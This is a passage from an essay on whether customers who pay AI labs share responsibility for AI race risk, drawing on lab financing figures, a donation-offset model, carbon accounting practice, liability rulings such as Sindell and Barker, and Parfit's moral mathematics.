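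Good evidence indicates that the largest labs can find money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic has spent very little of what it raised. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of it before revenue surged in 2026, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. If electricity is the limit, an extra dollar can't buy much speed. Tech Brew quotes the head of a cloud infrastructure company as saying that all the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for".

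The reply is that investors supply this money because they expect customers to pay. Epoch AI itself notes that growing revenue lets labs commit to larger purchases and gives lenders more confidence. Revenue also helps explain why Anthropic still has so much cash. According to Mowshowitz, its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Without customers, it would have had to use its reserves or sell more shares.

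Anthropic's public offering gives a rough idea of how much extra revenue could increase investment. The company had annualised revenue of $81 billion and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and it raised $107.3 billion from the offering and a related private sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its valuation was about 18.5 times its revenue, and the money raised was about 7.2% of the valuation. If both ratios applied to an extra $10 million of yearly revenue, the valuation would rise by $185 million and the company could raise another $13 million.

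The main point in dispute is whether the company would raise that extra $13 million. It could instead raise the same $107.3 billion by selling a stake 0.0009 percentage points smaller, which would make its owners slightly richer without changing its spending.

The valuation might not rise by $185 million either, because the ratio of 18.5 is another average. In early October 2026, prospective investors had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and discussed another cut of about $200 billion after technology shares fell. The first cut suggests that financial results matter a great deal, but the second had more to do with the stock market than with Anthropic's customers.

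Revenue can also make borrowing cheaper. In the main loan for Anthropic's chips, the chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover some of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion of debt covered by that promise and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that wasn't, partly because the lenders without the promise also get repaid later. A longer record of paying customers could lower the rate on debt without such a promise, and each percentage point cut from the rate on $4.5 billion would save $45 million a year. Cheaper debt encourages a lab to build more, but only if it can get the electricity and chips.

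The objection that revenue makes no difference to what labs can build is therefore strongest for a small buyer over a few months, when equipment is scarce and labs have cash. It is weaker over several years, because investors won't keep financing a lab that can't find customers. A buyer who accepts the objection completely should still explain why labs work so hard to win customers.

### An estimate in donations

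In October 2025, the writer Michael Dickens built a model around the effect of revenue on investment. He left aside whether offsetting is permissible and estimated how much a subscriber would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm from a dollar spent on a language model:

> donation per dollar = valuation per dollar of revenue × spending per dollar of valuation ÷ labs' yearly spending × cost of offsetting all their harm

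The first input is how much a dollar of revenue raises a lab's valuation. Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue, while a typical startup was worth about 7 times. Dickens suggested 7 as a median, reasoning that the rest of Anthropic's valuation reflected hopes for future products.

For the rise in spending from a dollar of valuation, he reasoned that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation.

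He estimated frontier companies' spending in 2026 at $66 billion. He started from the money that Anthropic ($13 billion), OpenAI ($40 billion) and perhaps xAI ($10 billion) raised in 2025, and assumed that these companies made up half of AI spending and that the money would last 18 months. Doubling the $63 billion total gives $126 billion, and two thirds of that falls in one year, so his assumptions give $84 billion, not $66 billion.

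The cost of offsetting all the harm was the hardest to estimate. Dickens thought that AI safety organisations spent between $30 million and $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. This gives a range of $300 million to $10 billion.

The model's mean result was a donation of $0.87 per dollar, and its median was $0.06. Multiplying central values by hand gives a lower figure than either. For wide ranges like these, the natural centre is the geometric mean, which is 10% for spending per dollar of valuation and $1.73 billion for the cost of offsetting:

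> 7 × 0.10 ÷ $66 billion × $1.73 billion = $0.018

This is less than a third of the model's median. The ordinary midpoints, 12.5% and $5.15 billion, give about $0.07 instead. The gap could arise because the model's distributions are lopsided, or because their centres are higher than the values Dickens gave in words. Either way, the choice of central values changes the answer almost fourfold.

The mean is far above the median because the estimate multiplies uncertain numbers. The result is very large when several inputs are high together, but it can't fall below zero when they are all low. If 95 of 100 runs gave 6 cents and the other five gave about $16.30, the median would be 6 cents and the mean 87 cents. More realistically, suppose the results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual shape for a product of many uncertain factors. A mean 14.5 times the median then implies a 90% range from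 about a tenth of a cent to $2.70, and only about one run in eight would exceed the mean.

Someone who wants to cancel the *expected* harm should use the mean. But the mean depends mostly on the rare runs where everything is high, for which Dickens had the least evidence.

The spending input is out of date. Anthropic's revenue over nine months covered 96% of its operating expenses, which puts those expenses at about $35 billion. If the fourth quarter is like the third, they will total about $52 billion for the year. The Decoder reports that in February OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion and a cash outflow of $25 billion for 2026, which implies spending of $55 billion. That forecast is probably too low now. Together, the two labs would spend $107 billion, and if that is half of frontier spending, the total is $214 billion. The next table uses this total and keeps the other inputs the same.

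| Labs' yearly spending | Central values by hand | Model's median | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (Dickens's figure) | 1.8 cents | 6 cents | 87 cents |
| $84 billion (his assumptions) | 1.4 cents | 4.7 cents | 68 cents |
| $107 billion (two labs in 2026) | 1.1 cents | 3.7 cents | 54 cents |
| $214 billion (if they are half) | 0.6 cents | 1.9 cents | 27 cents |

The lower rows shouldn't reassure subscribers much. The donation falls there only because the model divides a fixed cost of offsetting by more spending. If offsetting labs that spend twice as much takes twice as much safety work, the donation per dollar stays the same.

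The model also applies the average harm per dollar to marginal spending. Its first two inputs estimate how much extra spending a subscription causes. The model then divides that extra spending by the labs' total spending and assigns it the same fraction of the harm, which is correct only if harm is proportional to spending. If harm grows as the square root of spending, the donation should be half as large, and if harm grows as the square of spending, the donation should be twice as large.

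The model also leaves out the subscription money itself. With central values, a dollar of revenue leads investors to supply an extra 70 cents, but the lab can also spend what is left of the original dollar. At Anthropic, that averaged 66 cents in the first half of 2026, which would nearly double the extra spending. If labs would raise the same amount from investors anyway, the extra spending would be only the 66 cents.

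### Reporting shares and effects separately

Carbon accountants have learned that a company can cause harm elsewhere when it uses its share of a total to make decisions. Brander gives the example of Scottish whisky distillers, who reduced their reported emissions by burning leftover grain instead of fossil fuels. Livestock farmers who had been feeding that grain to their animals then had to buy more soy meal, which contributed to deforestation in the countries that grow soy.

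The distillers' attributional inventories were correct about the sources they covered. They left out soy fields because an attributional inventory counts only the sources assigned to a distiller by rules set in advance. A consequential study counts whatever a decision affects, in this case the change of fuel, so it would include the soy and leave out anything else that the change didn't affect.

Measuring a buyer's contribution would also require a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A reader of Brander's article pointed out that if the grain would otherwise have rotted and released methane, burning it could have reduced emissions overall, and Brander agreed. The inventory would be the same whether or not the grain would have rotted.

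The insurer could make the distillers' mistake by cancelling its contract with Lab A during a computing shortage. Its allotment of responsibility would fall to zero, but if a customer of Lab B took over the capacity, Lab A's revenue wouldn't change. The effect on race risk would then depend on what happened at Lab B, and to estimate it, the insurer would have to look at customers it has never dealt with.

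Brander also warns against mixing the two methods in one figure. The UK government's guidance for companies once gave recycled waste a negative emission factor, because recycling avoids emissions from landfill. Companies' totals no longer added up to actual emissions and didn't show the full effect of recycling either.

In July 2026, GHG Protocol described a plan for companies to use separate statements to report their physical emissions, their emissions adjusted for contracts such as renewable energy purchases, and the effects of their actions. Early feedback strongly supported the idea. GHG Protocol has not yet published the detailed rules, but it advises companies that want to start early not to net one category against another.

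The same approach would suit the insurer, which would issue two statements. In the first, it would report its allotment of one in a million, the allocation key and the estimate of total risk. In the second, it would describe its decisions, such as making a renewal conditional on longer safety tests, and estimate how each changed the risk compared with a stated baseline. If it estimated that its testing condition lowered race risk by 0.3 in a million, it would report that reduction separately and couldn't lower its allotment to 0.7 in a million.

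The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* goes further and argues against using supply-chain totals to measure performance, because a company can show a large reduction only by spending or selling less. It recommends keeping the totals as a rough guide to where a company should concentrate its efforts, and updating them only after major changes in the business. An insurer that followed this advice would calculate its allotment once, use it to decide whether its AI suppliers deserved attention, and judge later decisions by their estimated effects.

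## How courts and climate laws have divided harm by share

A person who sues for damages normally has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant. In a few kinds of case, this rule left injured people with nothing because nobody could show which of several companies had harmed them. Some courts and legislatures then held companies liable in proportion to their share of some total, without requiring this proof.

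### DES: a share of sales

From 1947 to 1971, American drug companies sold diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer or precancerous growths, usually after the age of ten. By then few people could find out which company had made their mothers' pills, because about 200 to 300 companies had produced the drug and pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock.

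Judith Sindell, who had had a malignant tumour removed, sued eleven drug companies in California without knowing which one had made the pills her mother took. In the nearest precedent, two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction, and one of them had hit a man in the eye. The court held both fully liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. But only five companies were part of Sindell's appeal, and the maker of her mother's pills might not have been one of them.

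In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let Sindell's case over the drug DES proceed based on the manufacturers' shares of sales rather than their number. Sindell alleged that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the DES on the market. If she sued companies that together had a substantial share of sales, each would pay the part of her damages that matched its own share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. One company had already done so by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

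The court expected each company to pay for roughly the harm it had caused. Suppose a company sold 20% of the pills, and 1,000 daughters each suffered $1 million of harm. If all pills were equally dangerous, the company's pills probably injured about 200 of the daughters. Paying 20% of every daughter's award would cost the company $200 million, the same as paying 200 awards in full.

This works only because every maker used the same formula, which made the pills interchangeable. If the company's pills had been twice as dangerous as the others, they would have caused a third of the injuries, and a 20% share of the damages would have been too small.

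Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. That is true of any single case, but the majority's answer depends on there being many cases.

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, divided liability for injuries from the pregnancy drug DES by each company's share of the national market. The state had nearly 500 DES cases pending, and the court chose the national market because litigants in California had spent years trying to measure smaller ones. It accepted that national shares wouldn't match the injuries each company had caused in New York, and based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large. A company therefore couldn't escape liability by proving that it hadn't made a particular mother's pills, though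 it could if it had never sold DES for use in pregnancy.

The spending formula is closer to *Hymowitz* than to *Sindell*. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, so there may be no series of cases over which overpayments and underpayments could even out. *Hymowitz* doesn't need such a series because it bases liability on the risk each company created. The insurer could also seek an exception like the one for DES sold for other purposes, by arguing that the older models it buys add nothing to the race.

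States disagreed about what to do when some companies were missing from a lawsuit. In New York, and in California after a later ruling, a plaintiff who sued companies with 60% of the market got 60% of her damages. Washington's courts presumed that the companies before them had equal shares adding up to 100%. A company could prove that its real share was smaller, and those that couldn't prove theirs made up the difference. Courts in Missouri and Iowa refused to create any remedy.

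### Mesothelioma: a share of exposure

Mesothelioma is a cancer caused by asbestos, probably through a single exposure, and it can appear decades later. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in *Fairchild* that a worker wrongfully exposed by several employers could sue any of them without proving whose asbestos caused the cancer. The court did not decide how much that employer had to pay.

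In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the UK House of Lords decided that Corus owed only its own share of the damages for the death of Mr Barker, who died of mesothelioma in 1996. Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks for one employer, for about six months for a company that later became Corus, and for several short periods when he was self-employed. The first employer was insolvent, and the lower courts had made Corus pay all the damages, minus 20% for Barker's failure to protect himself.

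Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, the risk itself is the damage. That risk can be divided among employers even though the cancer can't, just as people can hold different numbers of tickets in a raffle. Each employer's share would probably depend on how long it had exposed the worker, adjusted for the intensity of exposure and the type of asbestos.

He allowed a worker to claim only after developing the disease, and only if all the possible causes worked through the same mechanism. The rule would therefore not cover a lung cancer that might have come from asbestos or smoking. In *Barker v Corus*, an email to other lawyers, Kramer (2006) noted that only Lord Rodger dissented on dividing the damages, because he thought it inconsistent with the earlier cases.

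The ruling cost some families most of their compensation. In a case decided alongside Barker's, two insolvent employers accounted for 83.22% of the time that a Mr Patterson had spent around asbestos, and two solvent ones accounted for about 8.4% each. The lower courts' rule would have let his family collect full compensation from either solvent employer, but the new rule limited them to 16.8% from both together.

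Parliament reversed *Barker* within twelve weeks. Under the *Compensation Act 2006*, anyone liable for exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is liable for the whole damage. The Department for Constitutional Affairs (2006) explained in its notes on the Act that under *Barker*, victims bore the risk of an employer's insolvency and would have had to trace every employer to get full compensation.

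Under the Act, an employer that pays in full can still recover money from the others, and courts normally set each employer's share by length of exposure. The Act covers only mesothelioma. At Work Partnership reports that in 2016 the Court of Appeal held employers liable for an asbestos-related lung cancer, but each only for its own share.

A small buyer of AI could owe far more under one rule than the other. Suppose a catastrophe causes $10 billion of losses in the three-lab market, and a court treats the labs' customers like asbestos employers, each liable only for its share. The race raised the risk from 4% to 5%, so it accounts for a fifth of the risk and $2 billion of the losses. The insurer made 0.01% of all payments to labs, so it would owe $200,000. Under Parliament's rule, the victims could demand the whole $10 billion from the insurer, which would then have to pursue the labs and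 millions of other customers for the rest.

### Climate: a share of emissions

In the DES and asbestos cases, a company's share is roughly the chance that it caused the damage. With greenhouse gases, every tonne adds to the same warming, so a company with 1% of all emissions contributed a little to the warming that made a flood more likely, rather than having a 1% chance of causing the flood. Payments to a lab are more like emissions than DES pills, since they all go into one budget and no single customer's money builds the dangerous model.

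Richard Heede supplied the data that made claims against individual companies possible. In *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2014), he used production records going back to 1854 to estimate each producer's emissions, multiplying the coal, oil, gas and cement it had sold by the emissions per unit from using or making them. He traced 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. Most of these emissions came from customers' engines, boilers and power stations. Heede assigned them to the companies that had extracted the fuel, but one could equally assign them to the customers.

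Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He lives below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts, and he feared it would flood his home. According to Heede's data, RWE accounted for 0.47% of historical industrial emissions, so Lliuya asked the company to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, or about €17,000. He later reduced the share to 0.38% to match updated data.

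A court in Essen dismissed Lliuya's claim in 2016, partly because so many emitters had contributed to the danger. The higher regional court in Hamm allowed an appeal and heard expert evidence on the flood risk. In May 2025 it ruled against Lliuya because the danger to his house was too small. The experts estimated a chance of about 1% that a flood would reach the house within 30 years, and the water would probably have been too shallow and slow to threaten the building. But the court also held that German law could in principle make a large emitter pay for protection against a threatened harm in proportion to its emissions.

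Two American states tried something similar through legislation. Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in May 2024, and New York followed in December. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026), New York's law was meant to impose strict liability on companies that extracted or refined fossil fuels and were responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024. Together they would pay $75 billion over 25 years towards adapting the state to climate change, each in proportion to its emissions.

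Lliuya asked RWE to pay a share of the cost equal to its share of the world's emissions, which left everyone else's part unpaid, whereas New York divided the full $75 billion among the companies it covered. Suppose those companies produced 60% of the world's emissions and one of them produced 1%. Under Lliuya's method, that company would owe 1% of $75 billion, or $750 million. Under New York's, it would owe a sixtieth, or $1.25 billion, because the covered companies would also pay for the 40% that came from everyone else.

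Two federal judges struck down New York's climate superfund law, on 31 August and 23 September 2026. Both held that the federal Clean Air Act barred New York from imposing this liability, and that charging companies for foreign emissions interfered with foreign policy. New York had argued that it was only seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating future ones. According to Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026), the first judge thought this made no difference. Her decision relied heavily on a 2021 appeal ruling against New York City. In Mother Jones's *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026), the law professor Patrick Parenteau said that the 2021 ruling wasn't binding in this case and that other courts had severely criticised it.

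Neither judge decided whether it is fair to divide a cost by share of emissions. The companies and states that sued had also claimed that the law violated due process and imposed excessive fines, but Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) explains that the first judge didn't need to rule on those claims.

The litigation was still unresolved in late November. New York had appealed in both cases on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change* (2026). Vermont's law remained in effect while a federal court considered a challenge to it, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). The Supreme Court had heard arguments in *Suncor v. Boulder County* about whether federal law blocks state-law claims for climate damage. Andrée,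 Christensen and Paul (2026), in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, expect its decision to affect what happens to New York's law.

### How buyers of AI compare

All these claims started from a harm that had happened or that someone could measure. Sindell had a tumour, Barker had died, and New York was paying for stronger drains and roads. Only Lliuya's claim rested mainly on a future event, and he lost because the event was too unlikely, at about 1%. The race risk assumed for the three-lab market is about the same. A catastrophe would be far worse than shallow flooding around a house, and a court might accept a lower probability for a greater harm. But an engineer's survey of a glacial lake is far more reliable than any estimate of AI risk.

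If a smaller catastrophe killed hundreds of people rather than billions, courts could measure the harm and might be able to trace it to one lab's model. The victims could then sue that lab under the ordinary rules, without dividing liability by market share.

The contributions also have to be alike, or the law needs some way to adjust for their differences. Buyers' contributions are fairly alike, because one customer's dollar pays a lab's bills as well as another's. Labs' contributions would be less alike, because their models and precautions differ far more than DES pills did. Margins differ between products, but *Barker* allows adjustments for the intensity and type of exposure as well as its duration. A court could adjust spending in the same way if the labs disclosed their margins.

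A share also needs a known total. In the DES cases it was national sales, and in Barker's case it was all his exposure to asbestos. Lab A's revenue is known, but nobody knows how much risk the race adds, and that is the total to be divided. New York avoided a similar problem by writing $75 billion into its law. A legislature could likewise fix a sum for AI safety testing or emergency planning and divide that, but it would then be dividing a cost it had chosen rather than race risk.

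The defendants in these cases had also made or used what caused the harm. The drug companies had allegedly sold DES without adequate tests or warnings, and the employers had broken a duty to protect their workers. RWE is partly a customer, since it burns fuel to make electricity, but the emissions came from its own power stations. The insurer only pays Lab A and uses its models to draft letters, which breaks no existing duty to the people a catastrophe would harm. This lack of a breach is the biggest obstacle to applying any of these precedents to buyers.

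New York's law does not require fault, but a similar threshold for AI would still exclude almost every customer. The world emitted roughly 800 billion tons of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 2000 and 2024, so the law's threshold of a billion tons is a little over 0.1% of the total. In the three-lab market, a buyer would have to spend more than $100 million a year to reach 0.1%, and the insurer spends a tenth of that.

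### Why producers pay, and when customers might

One practical reason for charging producers is that 90 fossil fuel producers are easier to sue than billions of drivers. In the DES cases, making customers pay would have been absurd, because the customers were the victims' mothers, who had taken the drug.

The Supreme Court of California reasoned more generally that a manufacturer is in the best position to find defects and warn people about them, so making it pay encourages safer products. The court added that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost through its prices. Both reasons apply to Lab A, which decides how long to test its models and knows far more about them than the insurer does.

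Spreading the cost through prices can divide it in the same way as the spending formula. Suppose Lab A has to pay $1 billion a year in damages or insurance premiums and raises all its prices by 2% to cover it. If Lab A keeps its customers, the insurer's bill from Lab A rises by $200,000, which is its 0.02% share of the $1 billion. Suing the insurer as well would make it pay twice for the same harm.

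This stops working if a catastrophe costs more than the lab and its insurers can pay. The lab goes bankrupt, and its past customers keep the savings from prices that never included the full risk. The best argument for extending liability to customers is that someone has to bear the unpaid loss, and customers got better models sooner and helped to pay for them, while the victims may have gained nothing from the race. Parliament reasoned similarly in 2006 when it decided that solvent employers, rather than sick workers, should bear the losses that insolvent employers couldn't pay.

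The argument is much weaker for someone with a $20 subscription, who has as little chance of inspecting a model as a patient had of testing DES. It is stronger for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars, can demand test results before signing, and knows that a lab has broken a safety rule. American law already has a basis for liability in such cases, because a person can be liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to someone else's wrongdoing. The court in *Sindell* considered this principle but refused to apply it to drug companies that had merely relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. It would probably be at least as hard to apply to a customer paying the normal price for a normal service. If it did apply, the customer could be liable for the entire loss, however small its payments were.

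A legislature could write a narrower rule that applies only to large customers that kept paying a lab after learning of a specific safety violation. Each would owe a share of whatever the lab couldn't pay, equal to its share of the lab's revenue. If losses were $10 billion and the lab could cover $7 billion, a customer that provided 1% of the lab's revenue would owe $30 million. This would give customers a reason not to ask about violations, so the rule would have to presume that every large customer knows a regulator's published findings.

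## Whether a share of the cause is a share of the blame

A court can make a company pay 20% of the damages without deciding that the company did 20% of the wrong. But someone who hears that the insurer provides 0.02% of Lab A's revenue may well conclude that the insurer deserves 0.02% of the blame, and that this is too little to worry about.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued against the reasoning behind this conclusion. He called it the share-of-the-total view, according to which each member of a group produces an equal fraction of what the group produces. The spending formula applies this view to dollars instead of people.

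### Two rescue missions

In Parfit's first case, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, who can all be raised on a lift if four people stand on a platform to work it. Four people will do so whatever a fifth, the volunteer, decides. She can join them, or she can go elsewhere and save ten people whom nobody else can reach. If she joins, five people save a hundred lives, so her share is 20. Since 20 is more than 10, the share-of-the-total view implies that she should join, even though the miners would be saved without her and the ten people will die if she does.

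In the second case there is no fifth person, so all the miners die if the volunteer stays away. She could save 50 people elsewhere. Her share of the rescue would be only 25 lives, so the view implies that she should save the 50 instead.

| | Her share if she joins | Lives she could save elsewhere | What the view recommends | Total saved if she obeys | Total saved if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
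| First mission | 20 | 10 | Join | 100 | 110 |
| Second mission | 25 | 50 | Go elsewhere | 50 | 100 |

Parfit tried to repair the view by counting the volunteer's effect on the other rescuers' shares. In the first mission, her arrival cuts the other four rescuers' shares from 25 lives each to 20, so we could subtract that total loss of 20 from her own share of 20, which leaves zero. In the second, she raises the other three rescuers' shares from zero to 25 each, so we could add 75 to her 25. The repaired view gives the right advice in both cases, but it credits each of the four rescuers in the second mission with all hundred lives, so it no longer divides the lives among them. Each person's share is just the number of additional people who live because of what that person does. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees that this number is what matters and that dividing it by the size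 of the group adds no moral insight.

Buyers can make the same mistakes. Suppose Lab A has no spare capacity, and a new customer is waiting to take over the insurer's contract at the same price. The insurer has enough staff to move its work off Lab A's model or to help outside testers examine the model, but not both. Helping the testers would lower race risk by 0.5 in a million. Under the spending formula, leaving counts as a reduction of one in a million, so the insurer leaves. The new customer takes its place, and the risk doesn't fall.

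Suppose a lender will finance a training run only if four particular companies all sign contracts with Lab A. The run would add 40 in a million to the risk, so each company's equal share is 10 in a million. One of them considers signing and donating part of its profit to safety research that would lower the risk by 20 in a million. The donation would more than offset the company's share. But the run can't go ahead without its signature, so signing and donating would still raise the overall risk by 20 in a million, while refusing wouldn't raise it at all.

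### Shares as a way to divide a burden

A defender of the spending formula can accept all this and reply that the shares are meant only to divide a burden afterwards, not to guide choices. If the miners' families give the five rescuers in the first mission $1,000, it seems fair for each to take $200, even though any four of them could have carried out the rescue. Damages also have a fixed total, since the payments have to add up to what the victims lost.

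This is a good defence of shares as a way to split a bill, but it doesn't completely separate the bill from the decision to sign, because companies that know the rule in advance will take it into account. A company that expects to pay a quarter of any damages may sign a contract it would have refused if it expected to pay for everything its signature made possible. It would also have a reason to bring in more signatories, since each one would reduce its share.

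The law doesn't always divide liability either, as Parliament's rule for mesothelioma showed. *Does Participation Matter?* (Eggleston, 2003) quotes a 1965 summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, which also holds each cause responsible for the entire harm when the harm, such as a death, can't reasonably be divided. This rule applies even if one of the causes would have been enough to produce the harm.

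### When no buyer makes a difference

Asking what difference each act makes has its own problem. In another of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, because the man would have died without it, but it would be absurd to say that neither X nor Y did anything wrong.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is X and Y.

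This group is harder to find among a lab's customers. Suppose 5,000 customers each pay Lab A $10 million a year, and the lab would slow down only if its revenue fell below $45 billion. Any 501 customers could slow it down by leaving, but Parfit's rule gives no reason to pick one group of 501 over another. He noticed the same difficulty when five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so ten different pairs qualify as the smallest group.

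Under the rule, responsibility can depend on whether a buyer would have acted regardless of what others were about to do, which invoices don't show. In Chappell's example, Sam is about to kill a man, and Jane kills him first because this is the only way to save someone else. If Jane would have killed him anyway, she and Sam both belong to the group that harmed him. If she acted only because Sam was about to kill him, Sam alone is responsible. In the same way, one company might buy from Lab A only after checking that another customer would otherwise take the capacity, while a second company would have bought regardless. The two companies could deserve different judgments even if they paid the same amount.

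In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that it is hard in practice to say who belongs to such a set or how large each member's share of responsibility is. Members can also avoid responsibility by denying that the other acts took place. About 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. The government argued that the many other exposures needed to cause an injury had not occurred. By the time she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. A lab's customers can't easily use this excuse, because the lab's revenue shows that many others are paying.

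She also criticised Parfit for treating acts as either harmful or harmless, when most real acts raise or lower a risk. If an AI purchase makes catastrophe slightly more likely, a critic can object to that added risk without first working out which other buyers belong to the set. But this objection doesn't apply to a buyer whom another customer would certainly have replaced, because that buyer adds no risk.

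### Does taking part matter?

Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, shouldn't appeal to sets of acts at all. If X and Y are both about to shoot a man and X holds his fire, Y kills the man anyway. Only the killer's identity changes, and Jackson thought consequentialists shouldn't care about that. He added that a real shooter could never be certain his shot was unnecessary, so we can condemn each shooter for the harm he should have expected to cause.

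In 2000, Eggleston defended Parfit against Jackson by distinguishing how good an outcome is from how well someone behaved. Who fires the fatal shot might affect the second without affecting the first. In his 2003 article, however, he accused Parfit of inconsistency. Parfit gives the volunteer no credit for joining a rescue that would succeed without her, but he condemns X for joining a killing that would happen without him.

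Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, thinks that someone can hold both positions. They might believe that joining the rescue has some moral worth without believing that it is worth twenty lives. He also explains differently why X acted wrongly. X's shot made no difference to whether the man died, but besides making X a member of a group, it started a process that tended towards the man's death and would have been enough to cause it.

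Petersson applies this to overfishing, where each trawler crew might correctly believe that the cod would disappear even if it stopped fishing. The insurer's payment to a lab with a queue of customers is similar, because money of that kind tends to fund the race even if another company would have supplied it. Critics of the insurer can cite that tendency, but it doesn't produce a percentage, just as Y's shot didn't halve the tendency of X's bullet to kill.

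### Parfit changes his mind

Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*. He now thought we can explain all these cases by looking at single acts, if we separate what would be best given all the facts from what a person ought to do given the evidence.

He illustrates the difference with ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, and are equally likely to be in either. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third, although we know that one of the other two would save all ten. A buyer that divides its contract between two labs because it can't tell which is more careless may be in the same position. We shouldn't blame it merely because one of them later turns out to have been much worse.

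The same distinction explains the case of the two shooters. If neither knew about the other, each still tried to murder the man, and Parfit thought it fair to punish each as a murderer. If they planned the killing together, each did wrong when he agreed to it, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot.

Parfit's draft also suggests that a buyer whose departure would probably change nothing should still leave if leaving has no drawbacks for it and there is any chance that enough other customers will leave too. Leaving usually does have drawbacks, such as a worse model or months of work to replace the old one. The buyer then has to weigh them against the chance that its departure will complete a group of 501. If it knows for certain that the others will stay, leaving achieves nothing, and critics can fault only its motives.

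Parfit also denied that a group deserves any blame beyond what its members deserve. Philosophers still disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes some critics who doubt that groups can be moral agents and others who think blaming groups is unfair to individuals. Lab A's customers would be an unusually weak case for group blame anyway, since most of them have never met or agreed on anything.

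### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

According to Parfit's 1988 draft, we shouldn't assume that there is "some fixed quantity of blame, to be shared out". Two murderers don't each deserve half of what one murderer would deserve. (Parfit actually doubted that anyone deserves blame, so this was a claim about what blame would be like if people did deserve it.)

Michael Zimmerman had argued for much the same view in 1985. He rejected the common assumption that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. His reason was that every act depends on conditions outside the agent's control. A gunman, for example, succeeds only if nothing blocks the bullet and the victim isn't wearing a protective vest. If one of the necessary conditions is another person's act, that is no reason to consider the gunman less responsible.

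The pie view also lets someone get rid of blame by recruiting helpers. In *Who Is Responsible*, a man whose rival has fallen into a pit recruits a million people to drop one grain of sand each. If blame divides by contribution, everyone involved has committed about a millionth of a murder, and nobody is seriously to blame. The insurer could reason the same way about being one of 5,000 customers.

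If blame has no fixed total, the percentages that customers, investors and the lab deserve don't need to add up to 100%. A lab's managers could deserve severe blame for cutting tests, and a customer some blame for knowingly encouraging the cuts, without either reducing the other's blame. The double counting that ruined earlier attempts to divide the risk is harmless here, because it matters only when there is a fixed total to divide, such as a bill.

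A tiny share doesn't make a contribution trivial either. Chappell points out that a 0.002% chance of killing a million people equals twenty expected deaths. In the three-lab market, the $20 subscriber's allotment was one in 42 billion. If that were also the subscriber's real effect, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the subscription would cause about 0.19 expected deaths. Most subscribers probably wouldn't dismiss that if they believed it. They have much better reasons to doubt the estimate of race risk, or to doubt that their own $20 changes anything, than to treat 0.19 expected deaths as trivial.

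### Causes that come in degrees

Someone might agree that the number of wrongdoers doesn't matter but still think people who contribute more to a harm are more responsible for it. That view requires a way to measure causal contribution.

In 2016, Alex Kaiserman proposed a way to measure how much each cause contributes to an outcome. On his account, several events jointly cause an outcome if together they are enough to produce it and no smaller selection of them would have been enough. Each event can contribute more or less to making the group sufficient, much as co-authors can write different amounts of a book. Kaiserman measures this contribution using probabilities.

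Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern took a different approach in 2004. They ask how many other things, *N*, would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular act:

> degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

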